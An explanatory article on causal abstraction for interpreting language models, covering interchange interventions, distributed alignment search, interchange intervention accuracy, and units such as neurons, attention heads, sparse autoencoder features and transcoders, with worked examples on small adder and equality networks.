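# Choosing the right causal abstraction for explaining language model internals

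## The question and the terms it needs

A causal abstraction of a neural network is a graph of causes and effects that summarises how the network computes its answers. Although the network may contain billions of learned numbers, the graph has only a handful of variables that a person can name, with arrows showing which depend on which. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain language models from their internal workings, propose such graphs and test them by experiment. They can often propose several for the same behaviour, and it is an open question which of them, if any, is the right summary.

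Suppose a network takes in three numbers, X, Y and Z, and always outputs their sum. It might add X and Y first and then add Z, start with Y and Z or with X and Z, or add all three in one step. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, represent these possibilities as graphs with a single intermediate variable P between the inputs and the output O. In the first graph, P = X + Y and O = P + Z. In the last, P = X + Y + Z and O = P. All four graphs give the correct sum for every input, so checking outputs cannot distinguish them. Adding useless steps to any of these algorithms gives endless further candidates.

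Which graph is right may hardly matter for addition, but it matters more when a language model refuses a user's request, an example from *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026). The model might refuse because of an internal concept of toxicity, or because of something that merely tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. Where the two always occur together, both explanations fit the model's behaviour equally well. When a new request contains one without the other, the explanations predict different behaviour, and a model that relies on the concept of toxicity is much more likely to keep behaving sensibly.

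### Swapping in a value from another run

To get further, one has to change something inside the network. The standard method is the interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source. Then they run the base again, but partway through they replace some part of the network's internal state with the value that part had on the source. The rest of the computation continues from the changed state.

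Suppose the base input is (2, 3, 4), the source input is (5, 2, 6), and an experimenter suspects that a certain place in the network holds X + Y. On the source, that sum is 7. If the suspicion is right, copying the 7 into the base run should make the network add the base's Z, which is 4, and output 11. If the place holds Y + Z, the copied value is 8, and the network should add the base's X, which is 2, and output 10. The predicted output is 14 if the place holds X + Z and 13 if it holds the full sum. The correct answer for the base input is still 9, so the experimenter is testing whether the network makes exactly the error the graph predicts.

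Pîslar and colleagues also consider graphs in which P copies one input, which would describe a place where the addition has not yet begun. Including these graphs makes seven predictions in total. The last column lists them all for a second source.

| What P stores | Output predicted with source (5, 2, 6) | Output predicted with source (5, 2, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 12 |
| Y | 8 | 8 |
| Z | 11 | 14 |
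| X + Y | 11 | 11 |
| Y + Z | 10 | 13 |
| X + Z | 14 | 17 |
| X + Y + Z | 13 | 16 |

With the first source, swapping a place that holds X + Y or a place that holds only Z gives 11, because X + Y and Z both happen to rise by 2 from base to source. The second source gives different results for the two places. One successful swap is therefore weak evidence. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) work through the method on a three-number adder of this kind and ask for agreement on every pair of inputs. They also ask for a matching test of the place that is supposed to hold Z, because Z is part of the graph too. With digits from 0 to 9, there are a thousand inputs and so a million ordered pairs.

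The true graph may not be among the seven. For example, a network could have three internal units that hold X + Y, Y + Z and X + Z, and output half of their total. On the base, the units hold 5, 7 and 6, and the output is 9, which is correct. If the experimenter copies in the first unit's value from the source (5, 2, 6), the output becomes 10, which the table lists under Y + Z, although the unit holds X + Y. With the second source, the output is 10 again, but this time no row of the table matches. The experimenter learns from this mismatch that all seven graphs are wrong about this unit, but not what to try instead.

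### The parts of a transformer

The "place" in these examples needs a more exact meaning in a real language model. Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words, fragments of words or single symbols). The prompt "X+Y+Z=", with numbers filled in, has six tokens. The network keeps a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token and updates it in a series of layers. GPT-2 small, the older OpenAI model that Pîslar and colleagues trained to do such sums, has twelve layers and 768 numbers in each vector, so six tokens give 4,608 numbers after every layer.

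Each layer adds its results to the vectors it receives, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. Attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) both add to this stream. Attention heads move information between token positions, while MLPs transform the vector at each position separately. X and Y enter the network at different positions, so it cannot add them until an attention head has moved information between positions.

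Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single entry in an activation vector. A network doesn't have to store each quantity in its own neuron. Suppose one neuron held (X + Y) + Z and another held (X + Y) − Z. Neither would hold X + Y, but half their sum would equal it. A fixed weighted combination of neurons like this one defines a direction in the space of activation vectors, and several directions together span a subspace. An experimenter can swap one neuron, the output of one attention head, a subspace, or the entire vector at some position. In this example, swapping either neuron alone would change Z as well as X + Y, while swapping along the right direction would change X + Y without changing Z.

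### Causal models, mediators and indirect effects

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that gives the variable's value from the values of the others. The mechanisms determine the model's graph. The graph has an arrow from one variable to another, making the first a parent of the second, if changing the first while holding everything else fixed can change what the second's mechanism returns.

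An intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. In the graph that adds X and Y first, the mechanism for P is X + Y, and an intervention could replace it with P = 7. The mechanism for O doesn't change, so with Z = 4 the output is 11. This intervention is usually written do(P = 7), to distinguish it from observing that P is 7. Observing P tells us something about X and Y, but setting it doesn't, because P no longer depends on them.

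A neural network is also a very large causal model. It is unusually easy to experiment on because an experimenter can read any variable and overwrite it exactly, whereas nobody can set the state of every cell in a brain or every transaction in an economy. Explaining a network is still hard because it has so many variables and most of them have no obvious meaning.

A mediator is a part of the network through which the input affects the output, and which can therefore serve as a node in the explanation. To measure how much passes through it, researchers compute its indirect effect. They choose some quantity m to watch, typically the probability of the correct next token. They record m on an ordinary run, where the mediator V takes its natural value v, and again on a run where they force V to another value v′. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect as the difference:

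IE = m(V = v | input x) − m(do(V = v′) | input x)

For the adder, let m be the output and let V be a place that holds X + Y. On the base (2, 3, 4), V is naturally 5 and the output is 9. Forcing V to 7, its value on (5, 2, 6), changes the output to 11, so the effect is 9 − 11 = −2. Some researchers subtract in the other order and would report +2, so readers need to know the convention to interpret the sign. Taking the forced value v′ from a run on another input, as here, is called an interchange intervention. The forced value can also be zero, an average over many inputs, or the natural value with noise added, and the choice can affect which components appear important.

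An indirect effect is a single number, so places that hold different information can have the same indirect effect. A place that holds only Z, for example, has an indirect effect of −2 in the same experiment, because forcing it from 4 to 6 also yields 11. Geiger, Lu and colleagues give a similar example for integrated gradients, a method that scores each unit by its contribution to the output. Their network adds four numbers by way of two partial sums. When the input is (3, 4, 5, 2), one unit holds 3 + 4 and another holds 5 + 2. Both receive a score of 7, although they carry different information from different inputs. The scores correctly measure how much each unit matters, but a graph must also specify what the unit contributes, so the test of a graph compares predicted outputs swap by swap.

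### Reading a value and using it

An easier way to look for X + Y inside a network, and for some years the more common one, is to train a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from activation vectors. Recovering X + Y from a layer with a probe does not by itself establish that the network computes X + Y there or uses it later.

The first half of that conclusion may be true while the second is false, as Geiger, Lu and colleagues prove with a network of three internal units. The first unit holds X + Y, the second holds X + Y + Z and the third holds Z. The output gives the second unit a weight of one and the other two a weight of zero, so nothing later in the network depends on the first unit. On the base input (2, 3, 4), the units hold 5, 9 and 4. A probe on the first unit reads off X + Y perfectly. But when that unit's 5 is replaced with 7, its value on the source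 input (5, 2, 6), the output stays at 9, whereas the graph that stores X + Y predicts 11.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. Good enough instruments could make this possible, but that would be no reason to think the pond represents the word. The comparison relies on interventionism, an account of causation from the philosophy of science on which X directly causes Y only if some possible manipulation of X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. A probe finds correlations without manipulating anything, and many correlations in a large network play no part in the behaviour under study.

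Probes are still useful for deciding where to intervene. A large model has far too many places to test them all by swapping, and the Stanford AI Lab describes using probes to narrow the search first. Swapping then tests whether the network relies on the candidate a probe has found.

### Two accurate graphs that do not help

The complete network, with every neuron as a variable and every weight included, is a causal model of itself and predicts the result of every possible intervention. In this sense, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out, all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model are already known. But nobody can understand such a graph, so accuracy can't be the only criterion for choosing one. A person could follow the arithmetic line by line and still not know whether the model will work reliably on unfamiliar inputs or treat different groups of people fairly.

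The other extreme is a graph with an input, an output and one arrow between them. It is accurate for any network that always answers correctly, but it describes nothing inside the network. The graph in which P stores the full sum is barely more detailed, and Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model. It can pass the swap test in any network that adds correctly. If we copy the whole residual stream from the source at some layer, at every token position, the output has to be 13 regardless of the order in which the network adds, because nothing from the base survives to influence it. Sometimes the trivial model is also a complete description, as in the three-unit network above, where the only unit that affects the output already holds the finished sum. The swap that produces 13 cannot by itself distinguish such a network from others that add correctly.

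Cognitive scientists face the same choice of level when they study the mind. They can describe the brain's biochemistry or a person's behaviour, but much of what they want to know lies between the two, at what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level. For networks, Mueller and colleagues propose that a good explanation accounts for the most general effects with the fewest non-trivial causes. They need the word "non-trivial" because otherwise treating the entire network as a single mediator would count as a good explanation. Each variable added to a graph is another claim about the inside of the network that could be wrong. The graphs "X and Y first" and "Y and Z first" carry the same risk because they have the same number of variables, and they are equally easy to read. Simplicity therefore gives no reason to choose between them, so the choice has to rest on what happens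 when someone intervenes on the network.

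## When a simple causal graph counts as an abstraction of a network

If researchers use interventions to choose between two graphs, they need an exact standard for when a graph and a network agree on the effects of those interventions. The standard they use comes from work on causal models in general. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) asked when a detailed model and a coarse one can both describe the same system. For example, a physicist could in principle model a litre of gas by the individual motions of its about 10²² molecules, or by just its temperature and pressure. The two models are consistent only if their predictions match for what happens when somebody heats the gas.

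### Two routes to the same state

The definition needs two translations. One of them, τ (tau), turns a complete state of the detailed model, with a value for every variable, into a complete state of the coarse model. The other, ω (omega), turns interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the coarse one. Rubenstein and colleagues call the coarse model an exact transformation of the detailed one if the two translations always fit together. In a lightly simplified version of the notation that Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use for networks, every intervention i that ω covers must satisfy

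τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

Here L is the low-level model, the network, and H is the high-level graph. Run(L, i) is the state L ends in under intervention i. On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, they translate the intervention first and then run the graph. Both sides must give the same state.

When the adder's value for X + Y is overwritten with 7, the adder outputs 11, and τ maps its final state to X = 2, Y = 3, Z = 4, P = 7, O = 11. Running the graph under do(P = 7) gives the same five values.

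The definition puts two further conditions on ω. First, every intervention on the graph must be the translation of at least one intervention on the network, so that the graph contains no variable that an experimenter could never set in the network. Second, ω must preserve order, which means that if one intervention does everything another does and more, their translations must be related in the same way. Rubenstein and colleagues compared probability distributions because their models include random noise. A network without randomness has one final state for each input and intervention, so comparing states is enough.

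Their example of a failure comes from medicine. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but the total is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Suppose one diet raises LDL by 20 points and another raises HDL by 20 points. Both raise the total equally, so in the coarse model they are the same intervention, yet they have opposite effects on the risk of heart disease. No rule that computes heart disease from total cholesterol can be right about both diets. In the actual trials, some researchers found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease and others found that it reduced it. Adding up the wrong neurons can produce the same kind of contradiction.

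### A separate group of units for each variable

An exact transformation may mix the network's variables in any way, as long as the two routes agree. The resulting τ can be so tangled that a reader learns little from it about how the network works. In 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. The groups may not overlap, and a separate function computes each high-level variable's value from its group. Low-level variables outside the groups are ignored. Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied this definition to neural networks in 2021, using sets of neurons as the groups.

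The causal graph can have far fewer arrows than the network. In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, but some of these influences may cancel or make no difference once the units are grouped.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a network small enough to check by hand. It solves hierarchical equality, a task psychologists have used to test relational reasoning in young children and animals. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The graph for this task has four inputs, x1 to x4, and every variable in it is 0 or 1. B1 is 1 exactly when x1 = x2, B2 is 1 exactly when x3 = x4, and the output C is 1 exactly when B1 = B2.

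The network has the same four inputs, two layers of four hidden units, and a single output Y. Every unit applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first layer computes

H1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), H2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), H3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), H4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

Write a for H1 + H2 and b for H3 + H4. With inputs of 0 and 1, a is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it differs, and b does the same for the second pair. The second layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output weights for these four units are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so

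Y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

This gives 0.01 if exactly one pair matches and 0 otherwise. If inputs could only be 0 or 1, |a − b| would be enough. The negative weights are needed when inputs can take more values, as in (0, 1, 0, 3). Neither pair matches there, but a is 1 and b is 3, so |a − b| is 2, which would wrongly indicate that exactly one pair matches. Subtracting 0.99 × 4 brings the output back to 0.

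To align the network with the graph, Geiger, Harding and Icard assign H1 and H2 to B1, H3 and H4 to B2, and Y to C. B1 counts as 1 when H1 = H2, B2 counts as 1 when H3 = H4, and C counts as 1 when Y is at most 0. They leave the second layer unassigned.

For the base input (0, 0, 1, 0) and the source input (1, 0, 0, 0), we copy H1 and H2 from the source run into the base run.

| | Base | Source | Base with H1 and H2 from source |
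|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Second layer | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| C read from Y | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B1 and B2 in the graph | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| C in the graph | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the graph, the swap sets B1 to 0 while B2 stays at 0, so C changes from 0 to 1, and the network's output also changes from 0 to 1. Neither input produces a 1 in an ordinary run, so H1 and H2 cannot simply hold the final answer, as P does in the trivial model.

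A short argument covers every possible swap in this network. The output depends on the first layer only through a and b. Whatever input H1 and H2 come from, they sum to 0 if that input's first pair matches and to 1 if it differs. So swapping them changes a exactly as the graph changes B1, and the same holds for H3, H4 and B2. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a larger version for triangles, squares and pentagons and checked it by computer. This version has 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 base–source pairs for a swap of one variable and 531,441 combinations for a swap of both from separate sources.

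The argument depends on copying values that some input produces. If an experimenter forced both H1 and H2 to 1, this would count as a match under the rule "H1 = H2", but a would be 2, a value it never takes in an ordinary run. If the second pair also matched, the network would output 0.02, which counts as C = 0, while the graph predicts 1. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore leave the translation undefined for states that no input produces, so the claim that the graph abstracts the network does not cover them.

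They also show that any alignment of this kind breaks down into three operations. In the equality network, the first is to ignore the four units of the second layer. The second is to merge units into groups, so that H1 and H2 become one variable. The third is to merge values. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) indicate which of the two inputs was larger, but both correspond to the single value "different" in B1. Merging values discards information, but it can make the explanation better. In a well-known philosophical example, a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Citing crimson as the cause would wrongly suggest that the bird would have ignored scarlet.

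### Why neurons may be the wrong units

Geiger, Harding and Icard chose the weights of their network so that each comparison has its own neurons. Training gives no such guarantee. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what can go wrong with a network that computes "x1 and x2", again for inputs of 0 and 1. Its two hidden units are

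H1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2 and H2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°. The network outputs "true" if H1 + H2 exceeds 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1), where the sum is 1.88.

Suppose an experimenter thinks that H1 stores x1 and H2 stores x2. They take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and copy H1 from the source into the base run. According to the graph, x1 and x2 are now both true, so the answer should be "true". But H1 is 0.60 on the source and H2 is 0.94 on the base, and the network answers "false" because their sum, 1.54, is too small. The copied value of H1 includes a contribution of −0.34 from the source's x2, while H2 lacks the +0.34 that x1 should have added.

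The experimenter could conclude that the network does not store x1 and x2 separately, but this would be a mistake. If they turn the hidden layer back through 20°, they get two new coordinates:

Y1 = 0.94 H1 + 0.34 H2 and Y2 = −0.34 H1 + 0.94 H2

Y1 equals x1 and Y2 equals x2. On the base input these coordinates are (0, 1). Replacing Y1 with its source value gives (1, 1), and rotating back to the original coordinates gives H1 = 0.60 and H2 = 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network answers "true", as the graph predicts. The layer contains the graph's structure, but in directions that don't coincide with single neurons.

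To find a distributed abstraction, the researcher first applies an invertible function to the network's state, layer by layer, and then looks for a constructive abstraction in the new coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) call this function an alignment map in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Because the map is invertible, it neither loses nor adds information, and the researcher can always recover the original neuron values. Ordinary constructive abstraction is the special case in which the alignment map leaves the state unchanged.

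Invertible functions can do much more than rotate, however. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit in which one variable, D1, holds the comparison x1 = x2 and another, D2, holds the answer to the whole task, which the output copies. No variable in this circuit holds x3 = x4. But D1 and D2 are equal exactly when x3 = x4, so an invertible map can define B2 as "D1 = D2", and the circuit then counts as making both comparisons separately. Setting B1 to 1 becomes an odd operation, because the experimenter has to fix D1 at 1 and also change the rule for D2 so that it compares only x3 and x4. Geiger, Harding and Icard leave open whether anyone would want to say that this circuit implements the graph. They define implementation relative to a stated class of permitted translations. Most researchers permit only linear translations, and Sutter and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions,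 any algorithm fits any network if non-linear ones are allowed.

### Learning the rotation

In a trained network, nobody knows the angle in advance, and an activation vector with 768 entries can rotate in far more ways than one with two. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced by Geiger, Wu and colleagues, finds a rotation by gradient descent, the same method of repeated small corrections that trains the network. The researcher first chooses a variable V in the graph, a location in the network, and a number k of coordinates that are supposed to hold V. Training then proceeds as follows.

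1. Draw a base input and a source input. Run the graph on the base with V set to its value on the source, and record the output. This is the target.
2. Run the network on both inputs and record the activation vectors b (base) and s (source) at the chosen location.
3. Multiply both vectors by a rotation matrix R, replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source, and rotate the result back.
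4. Put the new vector into the base run, let the network finish, and measure how little probability it gives to the target.
5. Adjust R slightly to raise that probability, and repeat with new inputs.

The network's own weights never change, and neither does the graph. Only R does, and the software keeps it a rotation (or, strictly, an orthogonal matrix, which may also reflect), so that it cannot stretch or shrink the state. The swap in the third step has the formula

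b′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rb + P₁Rs)

P₁ keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, while P₀ does the reverse. In the network for "x1 and x2", R rotates the vector back by 20° and k is 1. A graph with several variables uses several separate blocks of coordinates, and each block can take its values from its own source. The coordinates outside these blocks keep their base values, so the swap should preserve whatever else the vector encodes.

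An ordinary intervention sets a variable to a constant, but after rotating, swapping and rotating back, each neuron's new value still depends partly on the value it would have had in the base run. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extended the theory to cover such operations, provided they behave like ordinary interventions in two respects: the order of two swaps on different variables must not matter, and a second swap on the same variable must override the first.

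### From exact equality to a score

Under the exact definition, a single wrong prediction refutes the graph. Trained networks rarely meet that standard on complicated tasks. Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer from Google, to judge logical relations between sentences full of words such as "every", "no" and "not". The model got 88% of a hard test set right. When they compared its internal states with a tree-shaped graph for computing the relation, the graph matched parts of the network but not the whole.

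Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which network and graph give the same output. For n pairs of a base input b and a source input s,

IIA = (1/n) Σ [N(b, s) = H(b, s)]

N(b, s) is the network's answer to b after the swap from s, and H(b, s) is the graph's answer after the corresponding intervention. The bracket is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise. When there are several variables, each with k coordinates, the sum runs over every combination of a base and one source per variable.

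The rotated network for "x1 and x2" has four possible inputs, which give sixteen base–source pairs. If the experimenter swaps the neuron H1 in place of x1, the network's output differs from the graph's on only the pair worked through above, so the IIA is 15/16, or 94%. Swapping the rotated coordinate Y1 instead gives 100%. Only the coordinate qualifies under the exact definition, but the two scores differ by 6 points. The score also depends on which pairs are tested. The graph predicts "true" for only four of the sixteen, and on those four the neuron scores 75%.

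IIA is one of many possible scores. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a general method for building such scores from a measure of how similar two states are, a probability for each intervention, and a way of summarising the results, such as an average. IIA compares only the outputs, counts them as the same or different, and takes the mean. Beckers, Halpern and Frederick Eberhardt had proposed using the largest error instead of an average, so that many successes could not hide one bad failure. An IIA of 100% over every possible swap means that the graph matches the network exactly on those swaps. Nobody can try every swap in a large model, and Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) point out in *PLOT* that a high score on a sample supports a graph without establishing an exact abstraction.

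### Results on trained networks

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on small networks that were trained, rather than built, to solve hierarchical equality. The objects were random vectors, and the networks answered perfectly on objects that were not in the training data. They tested three graphs, all of which solve the task. The first makes both comparisons before combining them, the second makes only the first comparison as a separate step, and the third copies the first object and leaves everything else to the final step. The table gives the best IIA from three runs of DAS on a network with 16 neurons per layer, with eight coordinates for each variable. Guessing would score about 0.50.

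| Graph | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| First comparison only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Copy of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The scores come from the same data that DAS used to fit the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high. Still, comparisons clearly fit the first layer better than a stored copy of the first object does. A rotation that isolates both comparisons also isolates the first one, so if the graph with both comparisons is right, the graph with only the first must be right as well. A near-perfect rotation should then exist for the graph with only the first comparison, and it presumably scored 0.90 because gradient descent failed to find that rotation. A middling DAS score can therefore result from a poor search as well as from a wrong graph.

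Without rotation, the scores for the graph with both comparisons were much lower. The best blocks of neurons reached 0.60, and the assignment of single neurons closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. But the search over blocks tried only adjacent neurons, and the order of neurons in this kind of layer is arbitrary. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld later reached 0.993 on the same task, with a network of the same width, by picking individual neurons from anywhere in the layer. Their method moves the neurons towards their source values by an adjustable amount instead of simply overwriting them. So this task gives weaker evidence against using neurons than the original comparison suggested. The advantage of other directions is clearer in a second network, which adds four-digit binary numbers. The two-stage version of Chang, Datla and Goldfeld's method averaged 0.79 on that network with blocks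 of neurons and 0.94 with directions along which the activations vary most, while DAS reached 0.99.

Even a perfect score may not show what a subspace contains. Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to a BERT model that judges whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", and adding a "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of the implication. The proposed graph has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS matched this graph to layer 9 with an IIA of 1.00, using 256 coordinates for each variable. The researchers then kept that rotation fixed and searched within the word-relation subspace, which split into parts that identify the individual words with an IIA of 0.98. The subspace was storing the two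 words, and swapping both also swaps their relation. When they searched the equality subspace for the identity of the first object in the same way, the IIA was 0.51, no better than guessing, which indicates that this subspace stored the result of the comparison without the objects themselves.

### What the researcher must supply

DAS learns the rotation, but the researcher has to provide the graph, the location and k. Geiger, Lu and colleagues suggest taking candidate graphs from linguistics and cognitive science, where people have already worked out how a task might be done. If none of the candidates is right, DAS yields only low scores.

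Choosing where in the network to search is a practical problem. A rotation matrix for one vector of 768 numbers has 589,824 entries, and one for all the tokens in a sentence would be far larger. With BERT, Geiger, Wu and colleagues searched only the vector of one special token, which the model uses to produce its final answer. They estimate that testing every set of 32 neurons out of 768 would take about 10⁵⁸ seconds, whereas DAS took about 18 minutes. But a researcher who doesn't know which layer to examine has to repeat the training at each one.

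Choosing k, the size of the subspace, requires more repetition. A subspace that is too small may miss part of the variable, while one that is too large may include other information in the swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a variant that learns the subspace's size together with the rotation. For each rotated coordinate, training also adjusts a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the source value replaces the base value.

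PLOT speeds up the search for locations by comparing effects before it learns any rotation. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld intervene on each variable in the graph for many base–source pairs and record how the output changes. They do the same for each candidate location in the network, swapping all or part of its activations. The recorded effects provide a way to compare graph variables with activation vectors, which can't be compared directly. Optimal transport then matches the two sets of effects with the smallest total mismatch, and DAS has to learn a rotation only at the locations that match best.

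Chang, Datla and Goldfeld tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with 26 layers, using multiple-choice questions such as what colour the sky is, given that it is blue. The graph has one variable for the position of the correct option and another for its letter. Running DAS at every layer gave an average IIA of 0.896 and took 510 minutes. When PLOT chose the layers, DAS scored 0.875 in 25 minutes. Almost all of the loss was on the position variable, where the score fell from 0.922 to 0.881. On the binary adder, the guided search matched the full search at 0.991 and took 15 seconds instead of 55. The researchers still had to write the graph themselves and list the candidate locations for PLOT to compare.

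## The parts of a network that can serve as nodes

Researchers using DAS look for a graph's variables in subspaces of activation vectors. Others build their explanations from whole layers, attention heads, single neurons or features that a second network has learned. Mueller and colleagues judge all of these by whether the explanation involves little of the network, holds for many inputs, leaves out unrelated behaviour and is faithful to what the network does. Explanations built from small units usually involve less of the network and include less unrelated behaviour, but large units are easier to search and tend to cover more inputs.

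Native units exist in the network before anyone studies it, so an experimenter who swaps one is certainly changing something the network computes. Learned units depend on extra parameters that a researcher has fitted, and the fitting can introduce errors or structure that isn't in the network.

### Layers, heads and neurons

The largest native units in common use are the activation vector after a layer and the output of a submodule, meaning the attention block or the MLP inside a layer. There are few enough to test every one. Swapping a layer's vectors at all token positions has the same effect as changing the input, which is how the trivial model of addition passes its test. Swapping the vector at a single position is more informative, because the other positions keep their base values. But it still replaces everything the vector encodes, so it can show that a fact passes through a layer,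 but not how the layer encodes the fact or how to change it without changing others. Mueller and colleagues think whole layers are too coarse to explain behaviour, though useful for narrowing the search for smaller units.

GPT-2 small has twelve attention heads in each of its twelve layers, 144 in all. Heads are suitable nodes for questions about how information moves from one word to another, and some of them specialise, for instance in grammatical relations. But a head's output is a vector, and almost every head has several functions, so swapping in a different output can change more than one thing at once. Other heads may also compensate when an experimenter disables one. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the correct answer's score, and a later head that is normally idle adds 2 points once the first head is disabled. The score then falls by only 1 point, which understates the first head's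 normal contribution.

Neurons are the smallest native units. GPT-2 small has 9,216 of them at its twelve layer outputs, and an experimenter can measure the indirect effect of each. In a machine translation model, researchers found neurons for the tense, gender or number of a word, and changed these neurons to confirm their roles. Most neurons are polysemantic, though, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers.

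A group of neurons can represent a concept that no single neuron does, but 9,216 neurons form more than 10²⁷⁰⁰ groups, too many to try one by one, so researchers learn a mask instead. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) gives each neuron an adjustable number that determines whether to swap it, and training favours masks whose swaps produce the outputs the graph predicts. Like DAS, DBM needs a graph, but it can't rotate the activation vector.

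### Subspaces and sparse features

A common explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept its own direction and only a few concepts are active at a time. Two neurons can hold three concepts in this way, with directions 120° apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron responds to all three concepts and the second to both B and C. Rotating the axes can't give each concept its own coordinate, because two neurons provide only two coordinates. Suppose B is active in the base run and A in the source run. Replacing the base run's component along A's direction with the source run's produces the state (1, 0.87). This swap was meant to change only A, but it also reduces the strength along B's direction to about a quarter of what it was.

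A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have more features than the network has neurons. It turns an activation vector h into a longer list of features f, and then turns f into an approximation ĥ of the original vector:

f = ReLU(E(h − c) + e) and ĥ = Df + c

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets c and e so that ĥ is close to h while few features are active. In the example, assume the offsets are zero and the three features use the directions A, B and C. When A is active, h is (1, 0) and its products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU leaves only the first, so ĥ equals h. When A and B are active together, the features are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and ĥ is only half as long as h. Real SAEs also make reconstruction errors, so a graph of SAE features leaves out part of the network's state unless it has an extra, unlabelled node for what the features miss.

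SAEs need neither a graph nor labelled examples, which is an advantage when a network's concepts differ from the ones researchers expect. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for a record of which squares held black and white pieces. Later work found that the network distinguishes "my pieces" from "the opponent's pieces", so the label on each piece flips every turn. DAS with a graph based on black and white pieces could have scored poorly without revealing the better description.

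However, SAE training involves no interventions, so a feature may accompany a behaviour without causing it, and researchers have to test for causation afterwards. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes how to build causal graphs whose nodes are SAE features, label each feature by what activates it or what it causes, and remove the features that a person judges irrelevant to the task. According to Mueller and colleagues, these graphs need fewer components than graphs of neurons to reach a given level of faithfulness, and removing SAE features reduces unwanted bias more effectively than removing neurons. The labels are a weak point, since Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) found in *From Directions to Regions* that, on average, only about a quarter of the active SAE features made clear sense in their context.

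Transcoders resemble SAEs, but a transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single vector. In a graph of SAE features, the MLP's hard-to-interpret computation still lies between one layer's features and the next. A transcoder replaces that computation with a sparse one, so a researcher can read from its weights which inputs activate a feature and what the feature adds to the output. However, the transcoder may compute the output differently from the MLP, because it is trained to match only the MLP's output and not how the MLP computes it.

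### Circles, magnitudes and regions

Some concepts don't correspond to a single direction. Language models encode the days of the week as seven points around a circle, and a straight line can't keep every day next to both of its neighbors. Other networks store information in the length of a vector, regardless of its direction. Mueller and colleagues regard such non-linear mediators as promising and little studied.

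Shafran and colleagues treat activation vectors as points that gather in regions. Their model, a mixture of factor analysers, describes a vector x in region k as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

Here μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions in which vectors vary around that centre, and z gives the position along those directions. The same direction can therefore mean different things in different regions. The model was fitted, without labels, to 100 million vectors from each of several layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. One region in Llama contains uses of the word "National", and its local directions separate the contexts in which the word appears. Another region covers films and has local directions for genre.

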